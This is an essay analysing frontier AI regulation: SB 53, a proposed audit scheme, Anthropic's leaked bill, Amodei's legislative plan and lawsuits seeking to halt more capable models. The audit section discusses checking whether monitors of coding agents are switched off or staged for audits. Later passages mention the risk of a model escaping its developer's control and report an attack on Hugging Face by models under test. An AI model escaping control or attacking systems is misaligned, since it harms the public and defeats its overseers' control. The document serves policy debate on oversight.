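SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments. They must disclose how far outsiders took part in those assessments, but don't have to involve any. They must also send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

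California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Much like advertising rules, the law punishes false statements rather than dangerous products. An awkward side effect is that a company is safer from penalties if it promises little and delivers it than if it promises a lot and falls short.

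There is some sign that developers respond to a legal duty to publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. thezvi takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Keeping two documents isn't evasion if the public one is accurate, but it suggests that the legal duty alone won't lead a company to publish its most candid assessment.

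### What an audit would involve

The White House accord calls for auditors without defining an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, fills much of that gap. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its coding agents do inside the company. (The example is invented, and the boundaries between levels are rougher than it makes them look.)

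- **Level 1:** the auditor tests the monitoring software but largely accepts the company's account of where it runs. The proposal treats this as the best of current practice and wants it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2:** the auditor also interviews staff and reads internal records to find out whether teams switch the monitor off. The most advanced developers should reach this level soon.
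- **Level 3:** the auditor takes still less for granted and looks for ways around the monitor across the company's systems.
- **Level 4:** the auditor can rule out that the company has materially deceived it, for instance by setting up a monitor just for the audit.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Auditors need more access at each higher level, which can include the model's internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and the records of safety decisions. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so the proposal would let a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's staff at Anthropic already work in a similar way.

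An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held, for example after a major update. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a job in the industry.

To keep auditors honest, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The new body would write standards for the government to approve, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This addresses a problem that access alone can't solve, which is that lenient auditors will get more work if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably do the auditing, so they have an interest in the demand for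 audits, though the new body could also withdraw their employers' accreditation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a narrower view of the role of outside assessors. It distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Confirmation assessments check a developer's finding, robustness assessments try to reach it by other methods, and supplementary assessments add evidence the developer lacks. All three are useful, but they start from the developer's own assessment. A reviewer asked only to confirm Anthropic's staff survey would have recounted the answers, whereas in its May review, METR also asked whether such a survey could support the conclusion at all.

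### Anthropic's leaked bill: the government must prove danger

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours.

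The dispute was over how a model could be halted. The department could not do it alone. It would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

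According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge at the hearing would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

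The government therefore bears the burden of proof, and must meet a stricter standard than the FDA does in court. When the FDA refuses to authorize a vape, judges ask whether it acted reasonably. Here, the judge would weigh the science afresh. A model would stay in use if nobody had established whether it was safe.

The word "imminent" makes the burden even heavier. If experts estimate a 1% chance that a model will contribute to an attack killing 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the draft's threshold. Yet a judge could easily decide that an unlikely attack at an unknown date was not imminent.

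In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reprints a reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino argued that because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, a court should apply a meaningful standard, as in workplace safety or chemical emergencies. He also conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". thezvi replied that AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

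There are good reasons for that order of events. A mistaken suspension costs a company some weeks of revenue, which a prompt hearing can limit, whereas nobody can undo the release of a weapon. But Anthropic also has reason to fear abuse, because the Pentagon had banned the company in February, before the suspension in June. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft was too weak. He still accepted that it "might make some sense" to limit emergency powers if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

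Distrust of the government doesn't explain the provisions on evaluators, though. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would set standards for evaluators and let the government halt dangerous models. Anthropic's draft improves on the act in some areas, including security and evaluators' access to information. The draft would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which matters because the July attack on Hugging Face came from models under test.

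Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53. Technology companies complain that differing state rules are costly to follow, and a single strong federal standard would be a reasonable exchange for those rules. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, the company told lawmakers that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

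### Amodei's November plan: the developer must keep up

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much stricter outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier".

The plan's details put more of the burden on developers, who would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model exceeded set capability limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules,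 and states could usually set stricter rules. The plan is an outline, not a bill, so it leaves open who would have to prove that the safeguards had improved enough.

The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. This would give evaluators far more time than the four business days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But if the developer may proceed once the time runs out, the burden shifts to the agency to justify further delay. The burden would stay on the developer if the wait ended only when an evaluator had accepted the developer's evidence.

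Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) collects safety advocates' objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Bullock liked the essay but said Anthropic should be judged on its lobbying, since the only federal bill it had backed was the leaked one. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

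The most fundamental objection came from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue "with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, the outcome depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Neither side could meet it, so the rule would amount to a pause if developers had to prove safety and would permit everything if the government had to prove danger. Approval would become the worthless stamp they fear only if the regulator accepted weak evidence because strong evidence was unavailable.

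Brivael Le Pogam, an opponent of regulation who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also complained that incumbents with large legal teams would write rules to keep rivals out. Court review is the usual answer to the first complaint, and the leaked bill provided plenty of it. The second has some force, since Anthropic has now drafted both a bill and its own principles, but rules that apply only to the most capable models would leave most start-ups alone until they reach the frontier. Trump objects that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei shares that concern enough to reject a pause, and he proposes tighter controls on chip exports to China so that US companies can be careful without losing their lead.

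*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Its prospects depend on the next Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a bill, but the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### The suit to stop more capable models

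On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits asked the court to act without waiting for Congress.

The nonprofits rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. The section covers business practices that break other laws or offend public policy, so the nonprofits do not need a statute that bans dangerous AI. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists the policies they invoke: safe development of frontier AI, the duty not to create a public nuisance, and protection of computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that bars AI developers from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

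Private plaintiffs under this section must have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the harms of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The companies may well challenge that claim of loss first, because doing so could end the case before anyone examines a model.

The nonprofits want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. Existing chatbots would stay available, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The case is at an early stage, and filing it does not restrict the companies.

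The burden of proof is on the nonprofits, and much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote executives on the possible destruction of civilisation, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. These statements are good evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that any given next model will cause it. The attack on Hugging Face and similar break-ins are stronger evidence, because they have already happened and fit the claim about unauthorised access. A judge might think they justify a narrower order, such as one on how companies isolate models during tests, much as California's DMV took Waymo off freeways but left it on city streets. The judge would also need a way to measure "more capable", and models rank differently on different tests.

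State governments are asking courts to put the burden of showing safety on the developer. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking among other things to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the eight states win, OpenAI would have to show that a self-improving model was safe before building it, which neither the EU nor California now requires of any developer.
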